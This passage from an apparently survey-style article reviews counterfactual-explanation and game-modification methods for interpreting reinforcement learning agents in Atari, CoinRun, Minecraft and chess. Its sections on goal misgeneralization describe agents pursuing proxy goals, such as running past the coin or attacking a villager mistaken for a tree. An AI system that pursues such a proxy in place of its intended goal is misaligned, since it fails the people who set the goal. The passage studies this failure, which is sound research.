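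The method uses StarGAN, an existing design for translating images among several groups. Its generator, *G*, receives a frame and the desired action. Its discriminator learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent would take in each. The generator learns to produce frames that look real to the discriminator and that it assigns to the desired action. A further penalty discourages unnecessary changes by translating each frame to the new action and back again:

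$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb E\,\bigl\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\bigr\rVert_1$$

If the generator removed a pellet unrelated to the action, it would have trouble putting the pellet back in the right place when reconstructing the original state. This penalty favours changes that the generator can undo, so it favours small changes only indirectly.

The method needs only recorded frames and actions, not the agent's internal numbers. Huber and colleagues removed duplicate frames and randomly chosen actions from the recordings, then balanced the number of frames per action. For one Pac-Man agent, skipping these steps reduced the share of pictures that produced the desired action from 59% to 45%.

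They measured this share, called validity, for five agents and both methods. The last column gives the chance of matching the desired action by picking one at random:

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard rewards | 59% | 28% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 46% | 20% | 20% |
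| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% | 17% | 17% |

For four of the five agents, the earlier method did about as well as chance. People had used its pictures to find the hidden ship, but most of those pictures evidently do not show a state in which the agent would take the action given in the caption. GANterfactual-RL is much better, but about half of its pictures for the Pac-Man agents are also wrong. One likely reason is that its generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action, not from the agent itself. The test may also underestimate both methods, because the agents are designed to take four successive frames as input and the researchers gave them the same picture four times, so nothing appeared to be moving.

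A simple remedy is to run every generated frame through the agent and show people only those that produce the desired action. In their user study of the three Pac-Man agents from the table, Huber and colleagues instead showed whatever frame each method generated for a given state. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned one point per agent if they chose the object its rewards centred on and no wrong ones.

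| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No altered frames | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than each of the others. Participants who saw the earlier method's pictures scored higher than the group with no altered frames, although the researchers had expected those pictures to mislead people.

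The exclusion rules may have exaggerated the advantage. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at an altered frame, wrote nonsense or finished unusually fast. The first rule couldn't remove anyone from the control group, which had no altered frames. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people and the control group lost none, so the GANterfactual-RL group may have ended up with a larger share of careful participants.

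A better grasp of the agents' strategies didn't help people choose between them. When asked which agent should play for them if they wanted to score more points or survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but the agent rewarded for staying alive survived over 6,000 steps and averaged 944 points, while the one with standard rewards lasted about 700 steps and averaged 2,036. The altered frames also didn't make people more satisfied with the explanations, and some participants complained about visual flaws in them.

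### Searching for situations the agent misjudges

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) search for any state in which the agent's outputs meet a chosen target, without starting from a particular frame. The target might be a high value for one action, a low value for even the best action, or a large gap between the values of the best and worst actions.

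The generator learns from 10,000 frames of the agent's play. Training gives more weight to errors in the parts of the frame that a saliency map highlights, so that reconstructions keep small but important objects. It also penalises reconstructions that change the agent's outputs. The search then adjusts the generator's 100 internal numbers step by step towards the target, with a penalty for leaving the range seen in training.

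The researchers tested the generator by letting agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent averaged 14 points, the same as with the real screen, but its score fell to −8 with a plain generator that lacked the two additions. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the full method. The reconstructions had apparently lost something the agent needed, so conclusions from generated Q\*bert frames are less reliable.

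The best-known result concerns a Seaquest agent that had not learned to surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which the agent gave each action a high value. For every action, many of these frames showed the oxygen nearly gone, when the only sensible choice is to go up. This made them suspect the flaw, and they confirmed it in further games.

The pictures alone were weaker evidence than they seemed. An agent that never surfaces is often low on oxygen, so a generator trained on its games would often draw a low oxygen meter even without a target. Comparing the pictures with random samples from the same generator would show how much the search added. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found the flaw by checking the 10,000 training frames, but reviewing a few generated ones is much quicker.

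### Goals, events and other reasons that a frame can't show

All of these programs change what is on the screen. Gajcin and Dusparic argue in their survey that an explanation may also need to change the agent's goal, its priorities among competing objectives, an unexpected event, or the social rules it is expected to follow. For example, a passenger in an automated taxi may wonder why it has taken a longer route. The useful answer, which no change to the car's position would reveal, could be that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else and would have taken the shorter route if its only goal had been to drop off the current passenger.

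They also extend explanations from single actions to plans and whole policies. Combining five kinds of cause with these three kinds of outcome gives fifteen types of question. The Atari methods answer only the question of which features would have to differ for the agent to choose another action.

Some of the other questions are hard to answer for an ordinary game-playing agent. If an agent receives its current goal as part of its input, a researcher can change the goal and see what the agent does. A Pac-Man agent trained on a single score has no such input. Retraining it with different rewards would produce another agent, as with the three Pac-Man agents above, so it would not show what the original agent would do if it had a different goal.

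Gajcin and Dusparic also give a chess example in which a standard search method started from one position and looked for a similar one where the best move would be from c4 to c8. The position it found looks very much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. They consider the result useless to someone who wants to know how to bring about the desired move.

A player who wants advice needs a counterfactual position they can reach from the current one, but a researcher who wants to know what the agent responds to needs a position similar to those it met in training, which may be unreachable. In the corridor, for example, the agent may have seen many levels with the coin on its left, even though the coin in this level can't get there.

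### Looking only at states the agent could reach

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, build reachability into the search. Instead of editing a state, their program tries out sequences of actions from it and looks for one that leads to a state where the agent takes the desired action *a*′. It scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be low:

$$L=\alpha R+\beta F+\gamma S$$

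$$R=\text{number of actions},\qquad F=1-\prod_i p(a_i),\qquad S=1-P(\text{agent then takes } a')$$

Here *p*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability of each action under the agent's policy, estimated from its Q-values, and α, β and γ are weights that the researcher sets. *R* is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent would take each of the three actions in a sequence with a probability of 0.9, and eight out of ten simulations end in a state where it takes *a*′. Then *F* is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, and *S* is 0.2.

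*F* excludes explanations that depend on out-of-character behaviour. In one example, an agent must pick up either a red or a blue key before going to a door. It may be true that the agent would now be heading for the door if it had taken the red key, but if the agent always prefers the blue key, this explains little about how it plays.

RACCER explores the possible sequences with a tree search that spends more time on promising branches. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it on Frozen Lake and on a 5×5 grid where the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, both far smaller than an Atari game. They report that RACCER scored better than GANterfactual-RL on both similarity and reachability, and that its explanations helped people understand and predict the agents' behaviour better.

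Reachable states are less helpful for finding a cause. After several moves, the new state may differ from the old one in a dozen features, because some objects move by themselves. In Space Invaders, the ship, the aliens and the bullets would all be in new places, and a viewer couldn't tell which change made the agent choose a different action. The nearest real frames in Olson and colleagues' study had the same weakness. A researcher could narrow down the cause by restoring the changed features one at a time and checking when the agent goes back to its original action, although this would mean testing states that the game may never reach.

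### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares the two approaches outside games. In a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, a PPO agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Its input has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the type of day.

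They adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of features and tested it against three versions of RACCER. One uses the original tree search. The other two use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best action sequences found so far. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind changes actions the agent has already taken. The comparison covered 100 states with a large gap between the best and worst actions:

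| Method | Training | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 50,000 s | Under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

A result counted as plausible if it met three conditions, one of which was that no station held more bikes than it had room for. RACCER's states meet such conditions automatically because they come from the simulator. GANterfactual-RL learns each feature's typical values but not the rules that connect them. A program could discard results that break the three conditions, but it would still keep some states that meet them and never occur for some other reason.

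All four methods found an explanation for 99% of the states, but the task made this fairly easy. The agent chooses a source station, a destination and up to ten bikes to move, which gives around 250 combinations. The researchers accepted any change of action, so moving nine bikes instead of ten would count. Explaining why the agent did not send bikes to a particular station would be a harder test.

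The tree search made the smallest changes, but it still altered about 12 of the 38 features on average, which is a lot for a person to take in. GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, so it is unclear whether a user could work out from 12 simultaneous changes why the agent moved the bikes.

### Changing what the agent did

Another group of methods keeps the starting state fixed and searches for different actions that would have led to a better result. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a failure and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find action sequences that would have prevented it with few changes and high certainty, even when the environment is partly random. It returns several different sequences so that users can choose the correction they prefer.

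Where actions are continuous, such as engine thrust, there are infinitely many alternatives. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that earns more reward while staying close to the original one. They measure the difference between the original actions *a*ₜ and the new ones *a*′ₜ as

$$D=\sum_t \frac{|a_t-a'_t|}{|a_t|+\delta}$$

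where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This measure makes changes to gentle actions expensive. Ignoring δ, raising the thrust from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.2 to *D*, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 2.

The method trains a new policy on the usual reward minus a penalty proportional to *D*, rather than searching separately for each sequence. In Lunar Lander, this policy found a better sequence for 81% of the test cases, compared with 61% when the researchers let the original policy play again from the same point. When they varied the strength of gravity, the figures were 82% and 50%. Each test set had only 12 sequences. The original policy had also trained for just 3,000 steps in the first setting, so it probably had plenty of room for improvement.

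The method was also tested on simulated diabetes patients. In one example, small changes to an hour of insulin doses raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. The example shows what would have worked better, but not why the original policy chose its doses. Like COViz, which shows what happens after the agent's second-best action, the method shows the consequences of a choice. It can also reveal that an agent missed an easy improvement, which is evidence that not everything the agent does serves the reward.

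### Checking every nearby state

When a state is a short list of facts, a program can find exactly the smallest change that would make the agent choose another action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures the distance between two states by adding up their differences. A number that changes by three counts as 3, and a category that changes, such as a colour, counts as 1. The program first checks which action the agent would choose in every state one unit away from the original. Wherever the action stays the same, the program then checks that state's neighbours, and so on.

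This produces "minimal counterfactuals", the closest states in which the agent acts differently, and a "robustness region", the connected set of states around the original in which it acts the same way. The program doesn't have to generate a picture or approximate the policy, so every change of action it reports is real, though the states may not be reachable in play.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested three versions of a DQN agent in the 500-state taxi game:

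| Situation | Untrained agent | Half-trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's location | Drives into a wall; region of 9 states | Picks up; 3 states | Picks up; 3 states |
| Taxi has to drive to the passenger | – | Drives the wrong way; 1 state | Drives the right way; 125 states |

The three pick-up states differ only in the passenger's destination, which doesn't affect whether the taxi should collect the passenger. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changes the action. By contrast, when the trained agent drives south to the passenger, it takes an action that it chooses in a quarter of all states.

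They conclude that with training, regions shrink for actions that need precision and grow for general navigation. That fits these examples, but it means the size of a region does not show whether a decision is good, since a small region can belong to a precise agent or a confused one. In a game this small, a researcher can calculate the best actions exactly, so a better test would compare the agent's region with the set of nearby states in which the same action is best.

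The same comparison would help with their other example. In a small empty grid, a PPO agent moved forward towards a goal, but its region contained only two states. Elashkin and Grumberg call this decision brittle because moving the agent by a single cell made it turn instead. But the goal was diagonally across the grid, so different routes can be equally or almost equally short. If turning is about as good as going forward, the small region is more a sign of how the agent breaks ties than of a weakness.

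The results also depend on how the researcher describes the state. If the passenger's location is a category, moving the passenger to the far corner counts as a change of 1, the same as moving the taxi by one cell. If the location is a pair of coordinates, the same move may count as a change of 8, and the closest state in which the agent chooses another action may be different.

The computation needed for exact search also grows quickly with the number of changes allowed. If a state has 1,000 features that can each take one other value, there are 1,000 states with one change and about half a million with two. For larger games, the program can stop at the smallest number of changes that alters the agent's action. That is practical if one change is enough, but if an agent reacts only when an enemy is close and its own army is weak, it may take two changes at once to alter its action.

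## What does the agent do when the game is changed and play continues?

An edited frame can show an agent's value estimate and next action, but agents with different strategies often choose the same next action. If a researcher moves the coin in a CoinRun level from the far right to the middle, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that simply runs right will both start by running right. Only a rollout shows whether the agent goes out of its way to get the coin or runs past it. Rollouts also show whether small errors add up, because a change that barely affects the policy on one frame can still make the agent lose the game if it affects every frame.

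### Changing a game while it runs

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the original Atari games while an agent plays them. The games' source code isn't public, so the program overwrites values in the console's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take work. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the enemy's paddle, but changing one of them has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. Unlike ToyBox, which reimplements the games, HackAtari works with agents that other people have already trained on the originals.

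Different changes test different things:

- Changing an object's appearance tests how the agent recognises it.
- Moving an object tests whether the agent responds to the object or to the place where it usually is.
- Changing an opponent's behaviour tests whether the agent relies on the opponent's habits.
- Changing the rules, for instance by removing a danger, tests whether the agent's strategy still works without it. It may also remove the agent's main source of points.

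HackAtari can change the rewards too, but this affects only the score unless the researcher trains the agent again.

### Trained agents in easier games

A lower score in a modified game may only mean that the game has become harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* therefore used HackAtari mostly to make games easier. The researchers tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels, including DQN and the actor-critic methods PPO and IMPALA, on 17 games with one to four variations each. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each.

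The researchers also recruited more than 120 people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15. The table shows typical scores before and after some of the changes:

| Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance: player's boxer turns red (Boxing) | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
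| Appearance: paddle and ball turn red (Breakout) | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Position: shields move three pixels (Space Invaders) | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Position: different maze (Ms. Pac-Man) | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Opponent: enemy stops after returning the ball (Pong) | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Rules: no monkeys or coconuts (Kangaroo) | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
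| Rules: ice blocks stay still (Frostbite) | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA, which handled the changes best of the six agents, lost more than half its score in ten games. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice.

The study compares changes in performance, not levels. It subtracts the score of a random player, *R*, from the score *M* in each version, with primes marking the modified game:

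$$\text{change}=\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|}$$

A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent's lead over it shrinks from 38.6 points to 5.6, an 85% drop. People's lead over the random player grows from 5.4 points to 8.4, a 55% increase, although they still lose badly. In the changed game, the PPO agent scores only about three points below people, and IMPALA scores far above them.

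The formula also doesn't correct for variations that award more points. In one version of Asterix, the random player's score rises from 219 to 2,063, so an agent could play much worse there and still appear to improve.

### Pong with a lazy enemy

The Pong result is the clearest case of a shortcut because the researchers had a specific one in mind, using the enemy's paddle to locate the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes this shortcut in an agent with human-readable decision rules. The rules compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which flickers on the screen and may be a less reliable guide than the enemy's paddle.

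In the "lazy enemy" variation, HackAtari holds the enemy's paddle still from when the enemy returns the ball until the agent hits it back, so the paddle doesn't follow the ball during that time. The ball moves as usual, and every object looks the same. An agent that watches the ball should therefore do at least as well as before, whereas an agent that uses the enemy's paddle to locate the ball should miss many shots.

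The PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the variation. Those agents won by 18.1 points, so PPO can learn to play it well.

This check gave a different result in Kangaroo, where the player climbs to rescue a baby kangaroo and can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. PPO agents trained without monkeys and coconuts scored 0, as did agents that first played this version after training. This version is easier for a person who knows where to go, but evidently not easier for PPO to learn, probably because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. An agent that scores 0 there may never have learned to reach the baby, so the score doesn't show that it has lost that ability.

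### Would any unfamiliar input do the same?

Perhaps these agents are just fragile, and any unfamiliar input would have lowered their scores. *Physical Atari* (2026) gives good evidence of such fragility. Robots learned six Atari games, and their policies did worse in all six when transferred to another robot body. In Pong, a tiny mismatch in timing made performance much worse, although the game was the same.

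In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers could also change things the console's memory doesn't hold, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. They say small implementation differences prevent agents from transferring directly between the original games and these close copies. They also trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and found that modifications usually lowered the agents' scores. Without further controls, we can't tell whether those losses come from shortcuts or from general fragility.

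In Breakout, turning all the bricks red serves as one such control, because it changes far more of the screen than turning the paddle and ball red. The PPO agent scored 413 with red bricks, slightly more than its usual 391, but only 4 with a red paddle and ball, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low score. The DQN agent also kept its score with red bricks. The DQN agents that Beylier and colleagues tested did not keep theirs when the bricks were recoloured, so the effect of a change may depend on the exact colour or the training run.

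The corresponding control in Pong would change the enemy's appearance but let it keep following the ball. Recording the movement of the agent's paddle would be even more informative, because a score of −15 could come from an agent that relies on the enemy or from one that plays badly because the scene is unusual. The first should keep its paddle near the height at which the enemy stopped, while the second might let its paddle drift or shake.

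The Pong evidence is still good, because hiding the enemy and freezing it are quite different changes, and both hurt performance as the shortcut predicts. But the conclusion applies to particular agents. IMPALA's score fell by only three points against the lazy enemy. The scores of two PPO agents that received simplified images of the objects fell from 18 and 19 to 12, so the training algorithm alone doesn't determine how much an agent relies on the enemy. All of these agents had also trained on a single version of each game, which did little to encourage behavior that would work in another.

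### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun agents train on many different levels, but this variety doesn't help if the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested agents trained this way with the coin moved to random places within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Counting the coins collected would not have shown this, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a similar test, *CoinRun* reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, rather than from seeking the coin.

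To measure such accidents, the 2021 study calculated how often its agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

The failure was easy to prevent. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The network can evidently learn to pursue coins, but it didn't have to in the original training levels.

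"Run right" and "go to the wall at the end" both describe what the original agent did. To test which description was better, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so "run right" describes the policy better. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall.

### When the coin affects the value but not the route

The object detectors in the earlier CoinRun study had shown that the coin raised the agent's value estimate. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran that study's published agent on levels with the coin moved. This agent also ran past the coin unless it happened to hit it. So the coin can raise an agent's value estimate in ordinary levels even if the agent isn't pursuing the coin.

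This is possible because the critic and the policy learn different things from the coin. In training, a coin in view means that a reward is close, which helps the critic predict the return. It doesn't help the policy choose a direction, because moving right is best whether or not a coin is in view. The policy chooses moves without using the critic, so it doesn't have to treat the coin as a target.

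The coin's effect on the value estimate in the altered levels is less clear. jbkjr and Langosco found that the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Coins also appeared in several of the network's patterns instead of one, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, a result they called inconclusive. In one game they followed, the value estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall. The larger comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with 950 images, found no significant effect of the coin at any stage of the level.

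In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton, the first author of the earlier study, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out problems with the attributions. The altered levels came from a newer version of CoinRun that looks slightly different, so they were less familiar to the network than the researchers had realised. The researchers had also used those levels both to find the patterns and to measure their attributions, so the coin's pattern might have dropped off the list even if its attribution had only weakened.

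Hilton suggested finding the patterns in ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions in the altered ones. A researcher could also check whether the coin pattern responds less to a moved coin or whether the later layers give that response less weight.

### Staged scenes in Minecraft

In a more open game, a researcher can build a scene around a suspected target and see what the agent does. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) did this with VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. VPT first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and was then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It normally starts by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

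In one scene, the researchers gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which gives 20 times as much reward. VPT chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. Two runs can't establish a preference, because VPT samples its actions at random.

Another scene shows how misleading a single run can be. The researchers gave VPT enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. In most runs, VPT used the logs and carried on with the task. In the first run, however, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went off to find trees, which could suggest that it pursues chopping for its own sake. The researchers needed more than 500 further runs to see this behaviour again.

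In the best-known scene, a villager in brown clothes stands under leaves and logs, held in place by invisible barriers. VPT punched him to death, which takes about 20 punches, in roughly 30% of runs. Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, and they describe this as pursuing the wrong goal. However, VPT may still be pursuing wood and be wrong about where it is. The real logs above the villager may also have attracted VPT. In one recorded run, it punched him for about three seconds and then looked up to chop them. Removing those logs, or changing the villager's clothes, would show which feature matters.

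The researchers also blocked any attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone but still chopped a tree, so the network apparently distinguished between them. It later got stuck trying to dig. This test was preliminary, and all the scenes used a single trained network, which Jucys and colleagues compare to a biology lab having only one rat.

### Telling a lost skill from a different goal

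An agent that scores badly after a change may no longer be able to play, or it may be playing well towards something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* turns this distinction into a calculation. For a recorded stretch of play τ, it compares two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

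The first is the probability of this play under an agent pursuing some reward *R*, averaged over many possible rewards. The second is the probability of the same play under an arbitrary policy *d*, which need not have a goal. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or policy is beforehand. If the score is low and the first probability is usually higher, the agent has a different goal. If the second is higher, it has lost a skill.

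The researchers tried this in a small grid. When they moved the goal and the policy reliably went to the goal's old location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was goal-directed. When they moved the starting point and a policy that had memorised its route got stuck, the probability was 0.07. In larger games, the calculation quickly becomes infeasible, and it is hard to decide which rewards are plausible.

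The experiments suggest a practical substitute:

1. **Check that the altered game is playable.** People or newly trained agents should be able to score in it.
2. **Measure the skills separately from the score.** In CoinRun, an agent that dies or gets stuck has lost a skill, while an agent that avoids every danger and misses the coin has not. As an example of a lost skill, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent whose view the researchers corrupt by changing the contrast.
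3. **Name the other goal and test it with a new change.** The passable wall did this for "run right". A claim that fits only the change that inspired it is weak.
4. **Offer two targets that are equally easy to reach.** In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, in 89% of 102 cases, so it followed the colour and not the shape. It could have reached either, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the choice.
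5. **Repeat the rollouts and compare them with accidents.** The invisible coin gives the rate at which an agent would succeed without pursuing the target.

Even with all five, the answer can depend on how the researcher describes the goal. Suppose recordings showed the Pong agent's paddle staying level with the frozen enemy. The researcher could say that the agent has a different goal, matching the enemy's height, or that it is still trying to return the ball but has lost its only means of locating it. Both descriptions predict the same moves in this version of the game, so the researcher would need to test the agent in another version where they predict different moves.

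## Do these readings explain the moves the agent makes?

A critic's estimate may fall when an iron pickaxe disappears, and an attention head may point at the enemy's hidden general, but neither necessarily affects the agent's moves. A critic can learn things that the policy never uses, as it did in CoinRun. A network may also contain information that a researcher can read but no later layer uses.

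*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts nine coloured shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The game reveals only whether it accepts each move. The agent often tries one rule first and switches to the other after a rejection. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the internal numbers of the agent's network as a list of features, few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

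That fits the strategy well, but the autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, so some match between features and actions was built in. Tan and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature changed the agent's moves, so the feature could be a by-product of the decision.

### When the value estimate picks the move

How much a value estimate can explain depends on how the agent chooses its moves. One way to see this is to imagine replacing every value output with the same constant during play:

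| Agent | How it chooses a move | With a constant value output |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Takes the highest action value | Every action ties |
| Chess program with search | Tries moves the policy suggests and evaluates the positions they lead to | Search mostly follows the policy's suggestions |
| PPO | Samples from the policy | Plays exactly as before |

Even a DQN agent's choice of move depends only on the differences between its action values. If a coin moves closer and every action value rises by 0.5, the agent still chooses the same move.

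In a program such as AlphaZero, search repeatedly picks the move *m* with the highest score and explores it further. In simplified form, the score is

$$Q(m)+c\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(m)}$$

where *Q*(*m*) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through *m*, *P*(*m*) is the policy's probability for *m*, *n*(*m*) is the number of visits to *m* so far, *N* is the total number of visits and *c* is a constant. A move that the policy considers unlikely gets few early visits. But if the positions after it have high values, *Q*(*m*) rises and the search returns to it.

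During training, a PPO policy can learn good moves even from a critic that attributes a state's value to the wrong feature. If the critic's estimates at the start and end of a stretch of play are too high by the same amount, the errors almost cancel when the discount factor is close to 1. This may help explain how the critic in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* could assign the highest value to the wall while the policy simply ran right.

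### A chess network that drops the right move

Leela Chess Zero normally uses search to choose its moves, but its network also plays well without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token per square, and its last layer feeds both a policy head and a value head. The policy head learned to match how often the search visited each move in self-play games, and the value head learned to predict the results of those games.

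Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network favours at each layer by switching off everything the later layers would add and passing the result to the policy head. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the whole network.

In some chess puzzles, the network ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solves. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move had a higher probability.

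The earlier layers might have found these moves by luck rather than look-ahead. Previous work had found that one attention head passes information from the square of the player's next planned move back to the square of the current move. To test for look-ahead, the researchers cut that connection in 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. This displaced the right move in 29.9% of the puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once displaced it in only 9.8%. Look-ahead therefore helped to produce at least some of the dropped solutions, and probably more than 29.9%, because the information can also travel by other routes.

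The value head gives the following average probabilities of winning:

| Puzzles | Before the player moves | After the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

On forgotten puzzles, then, the value head doesn't see the win in the original position, but usually does once the right move is on the board. These estimates don't contradict each other, because they concern different positions. They also fit the policy's behaviour. If the policy picks each move *m* with probability π(*m*), the value of a position should be the average of the values after each move:

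$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

Here *s*ₘ is the position after *m*, and its value is from the point of view of the player who moved. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the chance of winning and got 23.0% on forgotten puzzles, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%. If the policy always played that move, the sum would be 75.6%.

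The value head learned from games in which search chose the moves, so its estimates should reflect how well the agent plays with search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. The value head's estimate of 21.6% is much too low for a player that strong, even though it matches the policy head's failure to find the win. The two heads probably agree because they share the same layers and so make the same mistake, perhaps because such positions rarely came up in training. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either one explains the other.

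Comparing the values after each move would give the wrong explanation. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher value to the position after the right move than to the one after the policy's top move. A researcher who assumed that the network picks the move with the highest resulting value would predict the right move in nearly all of these puzzles, but the network plays a different move.

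### Why it drops the move, and when the value head rescues it

Of the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of these puzzles the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. Using 10,000 ordinary positions, they calculated which change to the network's activations would most increase its preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

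This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the push also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover answers the network had already found. Since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, almost anything that makes the network more aggressive should help. The researchers found that favouring such moves explains only part of the effect. They have not worked out exactly how the last layers override the solution.

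With search switched on, the same value head that had no say in the policy's choice becomes decisive. The columns give the number of positions the search may examine:

| | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles solved | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |

Search succeeds because it eventually tries the right move, and the value head then gives the resulting position a high value. In the 49 forgotten puzzles where the self-play search missed the solution, the value head had mostly rated the position after the right move as losing. So the value estimates help explain the moves of the full program, but not those of the policy network alone.

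### Does a policy contain a value estimate of its own?

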